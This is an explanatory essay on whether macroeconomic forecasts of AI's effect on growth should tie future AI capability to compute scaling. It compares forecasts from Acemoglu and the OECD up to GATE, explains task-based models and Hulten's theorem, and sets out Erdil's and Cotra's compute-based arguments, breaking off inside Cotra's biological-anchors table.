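# Should macroeconomic models of AI build in capability growth from compute scaling?

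## How capability enters an economic forecast

Economists who forecast the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on growth have to decide what AI systems will be able to do. *Capability* here means what an AI system can do at a given cost and reliability, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Most economists start from current capability or let it improve along a path they choose. Builders of *compute-centric* models instead derive future capability from how much computing power companies will buy and how efficiently they will use it. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether macroeconomic models should do this.

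### The spread of forecasts

Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (November 2025) lists fourteen forecasts of the growth that AI will add. The 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is near the bottom. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a slightly higher estimate in Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has published several estimates, including those in Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) and Filippucci, Gal and colleagues' *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025). The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel and the bank Goldman Sachs expect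 somewhat more growth.

The next two models produce much higher numbers. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to perform every task that humans can. Epoch AI, a research group, built *GATE* (2025), a growth model centered on compute.

| Forecast | Points or per cent a year | What the number measures | Economy and period |
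|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Extra TFP growth | US, ten years |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | 0.15 | Extra TFP and GDP growth | US, to 2035 |
| *Miracle or Myth?* (OECD) | 0.25–0.6 | Extra TFP growth | US, ten years |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD) | 0.4–1.3 | Extra labour productivity growth | US and UK, ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68–1.3 | Extra productivity growth (TFP at the low end) | Ten years |
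| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Extra labour productivity growth | US, ten years after wide adoption |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Total output growth | Simulated economy, after full automation |
| *GATE* | 30 | Total output growth | World, by 2035 |

The rows do not measure the same thing, and some of the distance between them comes from that.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything that an economy produces for final use in a year. A percentage point is a plain difference between two percentages: if growth goes from 2% to 3%, it has risen by one percentage point, although the rate itself is half as large again. Since 1947 US GDP has grown by about 3% a year on average and productivity by about 2%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

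Labour productivity is output per hour worked, while total factor productivity (TFP) is output that the amounts of labour and capital do not account for. If two bakeries have the same staff and ovens, and one bakes 5% more bread because it plans its day better, its TFP is 5% higher. A rise in TFP usually raises labour productivity by more, because it makes new equipment more profitable and firms buy more of it. Aghion and Bunel multiply TFP growth by about 1.5 to estimate labour productivity growth. The OECD's 2024 figures have roughly the same ratio, with 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth corresponding to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. Comparing the OECD's TFP range with Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points, which refers to labour productivity, would therefore overstate the disagreement.

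Cunningham lists the two largest numbers as excess growth, but both are total growth rates. Korinek and Suh's 18% compares with about 2% in their business-as-usual scenario. It is also a steady state that the simulated economy reaches late in a twenty-year transition, so it is a poor guide to average growth from 2025 to 2035. *GATE*'s 30% is for the world economy, which has lately grown at about 3%. The model produces this figure under its default settings. Ege Erdil, its lead author, says in a remark Cunningham quotes that he does not personally predict such growth for the United States over the next ten years.

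The decade in Goldman Sachs's forecast begins only once businesses have widely adopted AI, which may not be soon. A common mistake is to compare a ten-year total with an annual rate. *AI and explosive growth redux*, by Potlogea and Ho, contrasts Acemoglu's GDP gain of under 2% over a decade with growth of 30% a year.

The forecasts still differ widely. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) starts from a US economy of about $32 trillion, so 1.3 points of extra growth would add $416 billion after one year. On the same base, Acemoglu's 0.07 points would add about $22 billion, and growth of 30% would add $9.6 trillion. Compounding widens the gap, since an economy that grows by 30% a year is almost fourteen times as large after ten years.

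Later estimates have stayed near the top of the table. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* reports that the US Congressional Budget Office assumed in February 2026 that AI would add 0.1 points a year to TFP growth. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) raised their upper figure for the United States to 0.9 points of TFP in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*.

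### Tasks

Forecasters at both ends of the table use *task-based models*, in which output requires many tasks and either people or machines perform each one. An insurance company, for example, reads claims, checks them against policies, calls customers, inspects damaged cars and makes payments. AI might take over the reading and speed up the checking but leave the inspections unchanged.

For modest changes the arithmetic is short. Arnon, following Acemoglu, writes the gain in TFP as a product:

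gain in TFP = share of GDP in the affected tasks × cost saving on those tasks × rate of adoption

To estimate the share of the economy that AI will affect, economists start from *exposed* tasks, which researchers judge AI could do or speed up substantially. Arnon estimates that these tasks account for 40% of GDP, then assumes that only 23% of them will be profitable to automate, which leaves a little under 10% of GDP.

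The product leaves out how tasks depend on one another. If the insurer reads claims a thousand times faster but still has one inspector, it settles few extra claims. Economists call the inspection a *bottleneck*, a task or input that improves slowly and so limits total output however fast the others improve. Korinek and Suh include bottlenecks by assuming that tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is a poor substitute for another.

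### Compute

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During *training*, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model's output fits a large body of data. *Running* the model, or *inference*, means using the finished numbers to answer a request or carry out a task. Both involve an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The total number of operations is called *compute*.

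*GATE* stresses that training a model and running it have different cost structures. A company pays for a training run once, much like the research behind a drug, and can then copy the model freely. But it pays to run the model every time somebody uses it. More training compute tends to widen the range of things a model can do. More compute for running lets more copies work at once and, to some extent, lets a given model do better by working longer on a problem.

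The link from compute to capability is based on *scaling laws*, which are measured relationships between a model's performance, its size, and the compute and data used to train it. When researchers train a series of ever larger models, performance improves along a smooth curve, so they can predict a large model's score from the scores of small ones. These are scores on technical measures, and much of the argument about compute-centric forecasting is about whether improvements in them carry over to paid work.

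A developer can get more out of computing by spending more, waiting for better chips or finding better algorithms. Better chips raise *hardware price-performance*, the computing work that one dollar of hardware buys. *GATE* uses Nvidia's H100 as its benchmark, a chip that cost about $30,000 and performed about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Over a year, that is roughly 10<sup>18</sup> operations for each dollar of the purchase price, before electricity, cooling and networking. As algorithms improve, the raw compute needed to reach a given level of accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months, according to studies that *GATE* cites.

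*Effective compute* combines all this in one number by adjusting compute for better algorithms, so a method that needs half the operations counts as twice the compute. The gains multiply. If a developer triples its spending, a dollar buys twice as many operations, and a new training method needs half as many, the developer's effective compute grows 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 times. A better algorithm gets more out of every chip the developer already owns, whereas a better chip design helps only with new purchases.

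### Ten tasks

Suppose an economy has ten tasks, each accounting for a tenth of output, and AI can do two of them today. Using AI on a task saves a quarter of its cost, which is close to the average in the workplace studies that Arnon collects. By 2035, half of all firms will use AI on every task it can do. These last two assumptions stay fixed so that only capability varies.

A forecast can hold AI capability near today's level, so that AI can do two tasks now and the same two in 2035. The forecast then depends on how widely firms adopt existing systems and how much they save. Two tenths of output, times a quarter, times a half, gives a gain of 2.5% over the decade, or about 0.25 points a year. The OECD's slow-adoption scenario has this form, since Filippucci and colleagues judge exposure there by the language models of 2023. Their other scenarios allow for "expanded capabilities", meaning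 software built on top of those models. That choice is partly why the share of exposed tasks ranges from 50% to 80% in the most exposed industries, such as finance and software. But expanded capabilities raise exposure only once, and the underlying models do not improve.

**The modeller can choose a path for capability.** If AI learns one more task every two years, it can do seven by 2035, and the same multiplication gives a gain of 8.75%, a little over 0.8 points a year. Arnon uses a gradual path, on which the saving per task rises from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. Korinek and Suh use a steep one. In their model, tasks differ in how much compute a machine needs to perform them, and an *automation index* marks the hardest task that machines can do at a given date. The index grows exponentially at a rate they set.

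A modeller who does not trust any one path for capability growth can run several, as Korinek and Suh did. In one of their scenarios machines can do every task within twenty years, in another within five, and under business as usual some tasks always remain for people.

**Capability produced inside the model.** Here the modeller specifies a rule for how capability grows instead of choosing its path. Suppose each tenfold rise in effective compute adds one task to those AI can do. If investment and research raise effective compute tenfold every two years, AI can again do seven tasks by 2035, and the forecast matches the previous one. The forecasts diverge when something else in the economy changes. If investors pull back and each tenfold rise takes four years, AI can do only four tasks by 2035 and is halfway to a fifth. In the model with a chosen path, it can still do seven, because the capability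 assumption there doesn't depend on investment.

Automation also raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research, so the next task is automated sooner. *GATE* includes a feedback loop of this kind. Under the tenfold rule, each new task needs ten times as much effective compute as the one before, so growth speeds up only if richer investors, cheaper chips and better algorithms together increase effective compute faster than the requirement rises. Whether they would is an empirical question.

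Economists call capability *exogenous* when the modeller fixes it or sets its path, and *endogenous* when investment and research inside the model produce it. A modeller can accept that compute drives capability and still treat capability as exogenous, by leaving the economics of compute out of the model. Korinek and Suh describe their model as compute-centric and measure the difficulty of tasks in FLOP, but their automation index would rise at the same speed even if chip purchases stopped.

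### Capability, adoption and effect

In the ten-task economy, three things can vary separately: how many tasks AI can do, how many firms use it for those tasks, and how much output changes when they do.

In medical imaging, AI's capability has outpaced its adoption. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) notes that AI reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists. But a hospital that wants to use it must still deal with device regulation, malpractice liability and insurers' reimbursement codes. The OECD team forecasts adoption separately. They project that between 30% and about 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany will use AI in their core business by 2034, depending on whether it spreads at the pace of electricity or of mobile phones. That difference alone can double the predicted gain, even if AI's capability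 stays the same. Capability and adoption do overlap somewhat, because Arnon's 23%, the share of exposed tasks worth automating, depends partly on what AI costs, and cost is part of capability as defined here.

The effect of adoption varies even more between models. In the example, even if AI could do all ten tasks and every firm used it, cutting the cost of everything by a quarter would add only between two and three percentage points a year to growth over a decade, so no assumption about capability can bring that model near 18%.

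Korinek and Suh get there because their machines replace workers outright. Once people are no longer the scarce input, output grows in step with the stock of machines, and the economy can keep building machines out of its own output. Their long-run growth rate is then

*g* = (*A* − *ρ* − *δ*) / *η*

where *A* is the output that a unit of capital yields in a year (0.5), *ρ* is the rate at which households discount the future (0.04), *δ* is the share of capital that wears out each year (0.1), and *η* is a measure of how much households dislike uneven consumption over time (2). The result is 0.36 / 2 = 0.18, the 18% in the table. The speed at which AI improves does not appear in the formula. In their model that speed decides when the economy reaches such growth, and whether it ever does, but the rate itself comes from assumptions about capital and saving.

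The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey in which economists expected AI to be far more capable by 2030 than it is now, yet expected US GDP and TFP to stay close to their historical trends. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress, in which they expected major increases in growth. A forecast of low growth is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster expects AI to stop improving.

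## The case for forecasting from measured capabilities

Acemoglu's forecast, the lowest in the table, reflects his view of what belongs in a forecast rather than a claim that AI will stop improving. By 2024 Goldman Sachs had published its forecast of 1.5 points a year. The McKinsey Global Institute had suggested that AI and other automation might together add as much as 3.4 points a year to growth in rich countries, and some experts thought that machines able to do nearly everything people do might be close. In response, Acemoglu (2024) argues in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* that a simple framework "can discipline our thinking and forecasts". Anyone who uses his formula has to state how much of the economy AI will affect and how much it will save there, and others can then look for data on both. With the data he had, he found it hard to reach a large number.

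Working backwards from Goldman Sachs's forecast shows what Acemoglu means by discipline. The forecast of 1.5 points of labour productivity growth a year corresponds to roughly one point of TFP growth, or about 10% over a decade. On Acemoglu's figures, AI cuts the total cost of a task by about 14%. At that rate, firms would have to use AI on about 70% of the economy's work to reach 10%, whereas he expects less than 5%. Anyone defending the 10% figure therefore has to justify either that level of adoption or a much larger saving per task.

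### Hulten's theorem

The formula is a version of a 1978 result by the economist Charles Hulten. In an economy with competitive markets, a small productivity improvement in one activity raises total productivity by the size of the improvement times the activity's share of GDP. Suppose a country spends 5% of its income on haulage, and hauliers find a way to do the same work for 10% less. The country can then spend 0.5% of its income on something else, which is the whole gain. Acemoglu applies this result to tasks and gets the formula that Arnon later borrowed, except that Acemoglu's version has no adoption rate. He splits the affected tasks' share of GDP into two parts. He also converts the saving on wages into a saving on total cost, since most work also uses buildings, equipment and software that AI does not make cheaper. The calculation is as follows.

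20% of tasks exposed × 23% of those profitable to automate = 4.6% of GDP

27% saving on labour × labour's share of costs (about 53%) = 14.4% saving on total cost

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% more TFP after ten years

That is a little under 0.07 percentage points a year. (Some summaries, including Cunningham's, give the total as 0.71%, the figure in the April 2024 draft.) With the extra investment that higher TFP brings, Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise GDP by 0.93% to 1.16% over the decade, or by up to 1.56% if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier kinds of automation.

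Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. If a task becomes much cheaper, its share of spending changes, so a calculation that uses the old share is inaccurate. When tasks are complements, the share shrinks and the formula overstates the gain. The error is small for an improvement of 0.66%, but the formula would not work for Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy.

### Where the inputs come from

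The exposure figure originates in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which used O\*NET, a US government database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. A task counted as exposed if a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could let a worker finish it in half the time or less without loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, both labelled the tasks, separating those where a chatbot alone would be enough from those that would first need extra software built on top of the model. About 15% of tasks were exposed to a chatbot alone. With the extra software, the share was 47% according to the humans and 56% according to GPT-4.

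Acemoglu uses a finer index from the same project, coded with help from GPT-4, that grades how much of each task AI could take over. He keeps only the tasks where that share is more than half, adds them up by occupation and weights each occupation by what its workers earn. These tasks account for 20% of US wages, which he treats as 20% of GDP.

Nobody observed AI doing these tasks. Eloundou and colleagues warn that their raters did not come from a wide range of occupations and mostly did not know which job an activity belonged to. One activity on the list, "execute sales or other financial transactions", covers both online merchants, who can do it entirely on a computer, and casino cashiers, who hand over the money in person.

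A task can also be exposed to AI without being worth automating. On this point Acemoglu draws on *Beyond AI Exposure*, in which Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied computer vision, meaning AI that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks that involve looking at something and judging it, such as inspecting products or reading scans. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a worker has to be, estimated what a system that accurate would cost to build and run, and compared that cost with the wages a firm would save.

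Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera that did the checking would save the bakery around $14,000 a year. But they estimate that a typical vision system costs $1.765 million to engineer, plus about $243,000 a year to maintain. Even their stripped-down version costs $165,000 to build. Across US businesses, they found that firms would profit from automating tasks that account for 23% of the pay for work exposed to computer vision.

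Acemoglu extends the 23% to every exposed task, and admits this is "not an innocuous step". The extrapolation is large, because vision tasks account for 1.6% of US pay and he applies the result to tasks that account for 20%. He says he had no comparable estimate for other kinds of AI. He also treats the 23% as the share that firms could profitably automate within ten years, although Svanberg and colleagues calculated it using costs at the time.

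Acemoglu's 27% saving per task is the midpoint of the results from two studies. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professionals short writing jobs, such as press releases, and those with access to ChatGPT finished 40% faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) followed customer-service agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant, and the agents resolved problems 14% faster on average, although the best fifth did not improve. Acemoglu leaves out an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2023), in which programmers with an AI assistant finished 56% faster, because they all wrote the same well-defined piece of software and the assistant's training data contained many examples of it. Including it would raise the average saving to about 37% and the ten-year gain to about 0.9%.

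Of the three measured inputs, only the saving per task comes from watching people work with AI. The exposure figure is a judgement, and the profitable share comes from a cost model. Acemoglu says that nobody can estimate these quantities accurately and that readers should take the results as suggestive. Still, each input has a source that a critic can inspect and replace, unlike a guess at the total.

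Acemoglu then argues that 0.66% is probably too high. The experiments covered what he calls easy-to-learn tasks, where success is easy to recognise, such as when a program runs or a customer's problem goes away. In hard-to-learn tasks, which might include deciding whether a company should settle a lawsuit, the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success. An AI system cannot learn these tasks by trial and error, so it mostly has to imitate the people who do them now. Acemoglu assumes that at most 73% of exposed tasks are easy and that savings on the rest will be a quarter as large. This multiplies the gain by 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25, or about 0.8, and lowers it to 0.53%. He calls both assumptions speculative.

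### What cheaper computing changes

It is tempting to describe this as a forecast in which AI stays as it was in 2023. That isn't quite right. Acemoglu's exposure measure includes tasks that AI could take over only with software that nobody had yet built. He says explicitly that it anticipates improvements in several technologies, including computer vision. (He does set aside the most expansive of the exposure measures, as too speculative for the near future.)

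He also tests what happens if AI gets cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues had simulated annual cost reductions of 10%, 20% and 50%. If costs fall by 10% a year, the share of exposed tasks worth automating rises from 23% to 30%, and the product becomes 20% × 30% × 14.4%, or about 0.9%.

Svanberg and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of computing on graphics chips falls by 22% a year. Acemoglu regards even a 10% annual fall in the cost of using AI as aggressive. He replies that doubling the capacity of the chips need not halve that cost, because returns to extra computing diminish, other inputs become bottlenecks, and current designs have limits.

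The vision study supports his point about the other inputs. At the prices it uses, enough computing to cover one full-time worker's hours costs about $800 a year, compared with $1.765 million for engineering, so changing the price of cloud computing has little effect on the results. Even when Svanberg and colleagues assumed free data, free computing and a very small engineering team, the share worth automating reached only 49%. The simulation's 10% fall also applies to the cost of the entire system, including engineers, so it is a stronger assumption than a 10% fall in the price of computing.

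The result also moves so little because computing enters the formula only as a cost, and this reason matters more in the argument over compute. When the cost falls, more of the exposed tasks become worth automating, but no new tasks become exposed, and the saving on each task stays at 27%. Even if AI were free and firms used it on every exposed task, the formula would give 20% × 14.4%, or 2.9% over ten years, which is less than 0.3 points a year.

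Svanberg and colleagues build in the same restriction. They price a vision model with 144 million parameters, the size of a well-known 2014 design, and cheaper chips only lower that model's price. AI developers have also used cheaper computing to train larger models that can do things earlier ones could not, and compute-centric forecasters base their forecasts on this second use. Acemoglu's test shows that cheaper computing adds little if AI gains no abilities beyond those on the list, but it can't establish whether AI will gain them.

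Who builds the system may matter more than the cost of computing. The 23% figure is based on every firm developing its own system. If a single system did each task for the whole US economy, Svanberg and colleagues estimate that automating 88% of vision work would be cost-effective. They doubt this will happen soon, because a supplier would have to win over thousands of firms, many of which won't share their data, and a system that detects broken bones in X-rays may be useless for ultrasound scans.

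These obstacles look smaller for language models. According to the same study, language carries over from one setting to another better than images do, and firms already hold large stores of text. Companies also sell language models as shared services, so a small firm can use one without paying to develop it. The 23% figure is therefore probably too low for office work.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper by an overlapping team, models firms that choose how much of a task to automate. Each further step in accuracy costs more than the one before, so it often pays to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. Firms in the model would automate only about 11% of vision work, measured by pay, although the share again rises sharply if one system can serve the whole economy. Replacing Acemoglu's 23% with 11% would cut his estimated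 gain to about 0.3%, and using 88% would raise it to 2.5%. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from different models, but much of that eightfold range depends on how firms buy AI and very little on what AI can do.

### Larger numbers from the same formula

Arnon uses the same 23% and a similar saving per task, yet his estimate for 2035 is more than twice Acemoglu's, mainly because they read a scale differently. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five bands, according to whether AI could do none of the task, less than half, 50–90%, 90–99% or all of it. For convenience, they also gave the bands scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu treated the scores as the share of each task that AI could do. He counts only tasks above half, so he left out the 50–90% band, which has a score of 0.5. His 20% therefore covers only tasks that AI could do at least 90% of. Arnon uses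 the original bands and gets 40%.

Using 40% instead of 20% in Acemoglu's calculation would give 1.3%. How one reads a five-step scale therefore changes his forecast more than a decade of cheaper computing does.

| Calculation | Exposed | Worth automating | Saving on labour | Gain in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, main estimate | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Acemoglu, AI gets cheaper | 20% | 30% | 27% | About 0.9% in ten years |
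| Acemoglu, programming experiment included | 20% | 23% | 37% | About 0.9% in ten years |
| Acemoglu, hard tasks discounted | 20% | 23% | 27%, or a quarter of that on hard tasks | 0.53% in ten years |
| Arnon | 40% | 23% | 25%, rising to 40% | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |

Arnon bases his adoption rate on earlier technologies. Ten years after the personal computer and the internet reached the mass market, between 40% and 50% of workers were using them at work, and adoption then slowed. If AI follows this pattern, it adds only 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025 and about 0.2 points a year at its peak in the early 2030s. Less than half of the eventual gain arrives by 2035.

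*Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper, assumes that AI cuts the cost of a task by 30% and estimates the gains industry by industry. According to Cunningham's summary, this captures two effects that a single calculation for the whole economy misses. When banks become more productive, the firms that buy their services also save money, which multiplies the gain. But industries that AI barely improves become relatively expensive and take up a growing share of spending, which lowers the average gain. The paper's estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year is still four to nine times Acemoglu's.

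Using values from their own reading of the research, Aghion and Bunel get the highest estimates from the formula, with a median of 0.68 points of TFP growth a year. Acemoglu gets about the same amount for the whole decade. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, raising exposure, profitability and savings each to a little over twice his values is enough to produce this tenfold gap, even without a disagreement about the nature of the technology. Aghion and Bunel's higher figures come from a comparison with past technologies, not from any measurement of AI. If AI matches the digital boom in the United States around 2000, it adds 0.8 points a year to productivity growth, and if it matches electricity in Europe in the 1920s, it adds 1.3.

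The formula therefore constrains forecasts less than Acemoglu suggests. Careful economists can put in defensible numbers and get forecasts that differ by a factor of ten, although the formula does show which inputs they disagree on.

### The channels left out

The most serious objection to Acemoglu's forecast of small effects is that, according to critics, it excludes the channels most likely to produce large ones. He lists four ways AI can raise productivity: it can take over tasks from people, help people with the tasks they keep, improve the machines that already do a task, and create new tasks. His estimate includes only the first two. It also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up science.

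Acemoglu leaves out gains from better machines, saying only that generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. But much of the growth of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries came from cheaper steel, better machine tools and electric motors, which improved work that machines were already doing. The old and new tasks also overlap somewhat. He mentions computer security, where generative AI could improve checks that software already carries out, and similar methods help banks screen card payments for fraud.

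His treatment of new tasks is lopsided. Although he accepts that they could raise productivity more than cheaper versions of old tasks can, he estimates the effects only of harmful ones, such as deepfakes, manipulative advertising and addictive social media, and puts no number on the gains from useful ones. He draws on a study in which people would pay to use Instagram and TikTok as long as everyone else did, but would have preferred that nobody used them. From this he calculates that AI could appear to raise GDP by 2% while leaving people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of their consumption. He calls the exercise very speculative and leaves it out of his main estimate.

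Science is the largest omission. Acemoglu mentions AI's role in predicting protein shapes and finding new crystal structures, then sets the subject aside because large-scale advances "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and unlike his other inputs, it isn't based on measurement. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the paper, objects that a ten-year total is misleading if many of the gains from better science arrive in years ten to fifteen, even if every sentence in the paper is defensible.

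The best defence of Acemoglu starts with his ten-year horizon. A discovery made in year six still has to pass through trials, factories and purchasing departments before it appears in GDP. Economists at the International Monetary Fund who applied his framework to Europe forecast only five years ahead, because they did not think it could capture long-term transformation. Adoption is also usually slow. According to Cunningham's account of Aghion and Bunel, electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. If much of the remaining work is hard to learn in Acemoglu's sense, better results on tasks with a clear score may not carry over to it.

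This answer is good where the gain depends on work in the physical world, as with drugs or new materials. It is weaker for the list of exposed tasks. A firm that already pays for a language model gets the next version with little delay, so new abilities in office work can spread faster than electric motors did. The list also dates quickly. Few people drawing one up in 2018 would have included illustration or creative writing. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that tasks that seemed out of reach when they rated them might come within reach of later models. Ege Erdil raises this objection against every forecast that extrapolates from current abilities.

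It is harder to tell whether later progress has changed Acemoglu's own view. Greenspun (2025), in *A Nobel laureate on the economics of artificial intelligence*, quotes a summary from the spring 2025 issue of MIT Technology Review, in which Acemoglu expects AI to raise GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years and productivity by about 0.05% a year. The GDP range matches the upper ends of the two investment scenarios in his 2024 paper, and the productivity figure matches the version that discounts hard tasks. The summary contains no new calculation, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks of the models released since that paper.

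Economists using his method could respond to such models by repeating the exposure ratings with current systems, running new workplace experiments and putting the results into the same formula. The ratings he used date from 2023 and describe chatbots of the GPT-3.5 generation, so an update is overdue. Each new forecast would start from AI's current abilities but would still hold its list of tasks fixed for the following ten years. If AI's abilities grow steadily over that time, every forecast in the series will be too low.

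## The case for tying capability to computing power

An economist who fixes the list of tasks AI can do for ten years is predicting that AI will gain no new ability worth paying for in that time. Advocates of compute-centric forecasting think this is very unlikely and that assuming it leads to a large error. In the ten-task economy, when AI goes from two tasks to seven, more than two thirds of the gain comes from tasks it could not do at the start, and measuring the first two more carefully would not reveal that part of the gain.

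Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, describes two ways to forecast AI. One is to extend the trend from what AI does now and how fast it has improved. The other is to estimate a task's inherent difficulty from how much computing the human brain uses, how much training data exists, and how easily a developer can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Erdil accepts that the first method is often more reliable for tasks AI already does at some basic level. But there is no trend to extend for tasks AI cannot yet do, and he expects most of AI's future economic gains to come from these.

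### Forecasts built on current abilities

Erdil cites the first method's record as evidence against it. When Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 which jobs computers threatened, they assumed that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Deep learning, in which a system learns from examples instead of written rules, overturned that assumption within a decade.

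The next account failed in a similar way. From 2012 to 2019 the leading systems learned from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and were good at supplying missing labels. Some economists began to describe AI as a "prediction machine" that would lower the cost of prediction. Later models could also write and draw. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table in *Harvard Business Review* of what AI could and could not do. It does not mention question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics.

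Forecasters have repeatedly expected future AI to be a cheaper and better version of the AI of their day. Erdil thinks the label "generative AI" now encourages the same mistake. He calls Acemoglu's forecast a reasonable estimate for "LLMs, but better" (LLMs are large language models), but he doesn't expect AI in ten years to fit that description.

Erdil picked these examples with hindsight, and forecasters who reason from the brain's computing power have also been wrong. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing speed to predict human-level AI by 2010, and by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, recounts this history in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and still judges the method's record surprisingly good. Erdil's examples also concern AI's capabilities, not economic growth. Someone who failed to foresee language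 models in 2016 could still have been right about productivity over the next few years, because firms take time to adopt new technology.

Even so, the record is strong evidence against the assumption that the tasks AI learns next will resemble the ones it does now. Exposure lists depend on that assumption.

### The brain as evidence

For a task that people can do and AI cannot, Erdil turns to the brain. People manage the task with a physical organ, so some finite amount of computing must be enough. He gives four conditions that should together suffice:

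- about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second to run the system, roughly what researchers estimate the brain performs;
- about 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train it, since a person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30;
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which must take up much less than 100 megabytes, because the genome does, and which evolution found using far fewer than 10<sup>45</sup> operations;
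- as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime of learning.

By March 2025, developers could meet all of these requirements except the algorithm on most tasks. The largest training runs had passed 10<sup>24</sup> operations only about two years earlier. AI still fell short of people in many areas, so Erdil infers that its algorithms were worse.

The argument therefore depends on how much computing developers need to find a better algorithm, which nobody knows. Erdil assumes that the amount lies between what they had already used and the upper limit of 10<sup>45</sup> operations, and that each tenfold step in between is equally likely. They had already used somewhere from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations, and from 10<sup>30</sup> there are fifteen steps to the limit. If the cumulative total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of them, so the chance of finding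 the algorithm by then is 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for mistakes in the reasoning and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by training and running it with more compute.

Raising the upper limit does not change the result much. The researcher Ajeya Cotra estimates evolution's total at about 10<sup>41</sup> operations, and using that as the limit raises the chance only to 3/11, or 27%. The assumption that every step is equally likely is harder to defend. Developers use much of their computing to train particular models and serve customers, which may teach them little about better ways to learn. But researchers choose their experiments, whereas evolution searched blindly, so they might need only a tiny fraction of the computing it used. We cannot tell from this argument which effect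 is larger.

A 10% chance is also modest. If computing kept growing at the same pace until 2035, the same calculation would give 40%, or 20% after halving. Either probability would greatly raise a forecaster's average estimate of growth, but the most likely outcome might still be a small gain. Erdil's wider claim, that AI will learn many new tasks within ten years, requires much less than human-level AI, and the historical record supports it better than evidence from the brain does.

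The comparison with the brain supports a guess about which tasks AI will learn first. People see and move using very efficient algorithms but probably have no such advantage in scientific reasoning, so Erdil expects AI to catch up sooner in science. Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, however, imply that tasks requiring scientific skill will be hard for language models. If Erdil is right, Acemoglu left out one of the areas where AI will advance fastest.

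Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same estimate of the brain to calculate the cost of an AI worker. Running one brain's worth of computing for a year takes about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and a dollar spent on chips and electricity buys about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so the worker costs around $15,000. In a simple growth model with this cost and no technological progress, output grows by more than 30% a year as long as the economy saves at least a fifth of its income, because it can add AI workers as fast as it can buy chips. The result assumes software that matches the brain, the one condition that developers had not met. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, and warn that they are applying growth models outside the conditions in which the models have been seen to work.

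### Biological anchors

Cotra had already developed the brain comparison at length in a 2020 draft report that forecasts *transformative AI*, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra split the forecast into two questions: how much compute would it take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, and when could a developer afford that much?

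Cotra answered the first question by making six comparisons with biology, called *biological anchors*, and giving each a weight. Three of them assume a model that computes about as fast as the brain, but differ in how long the model must work before anyone can tell whether it is doing better.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computing as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
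| Short horizon | Brain-like speed, feedback after seconds or minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like speed, feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
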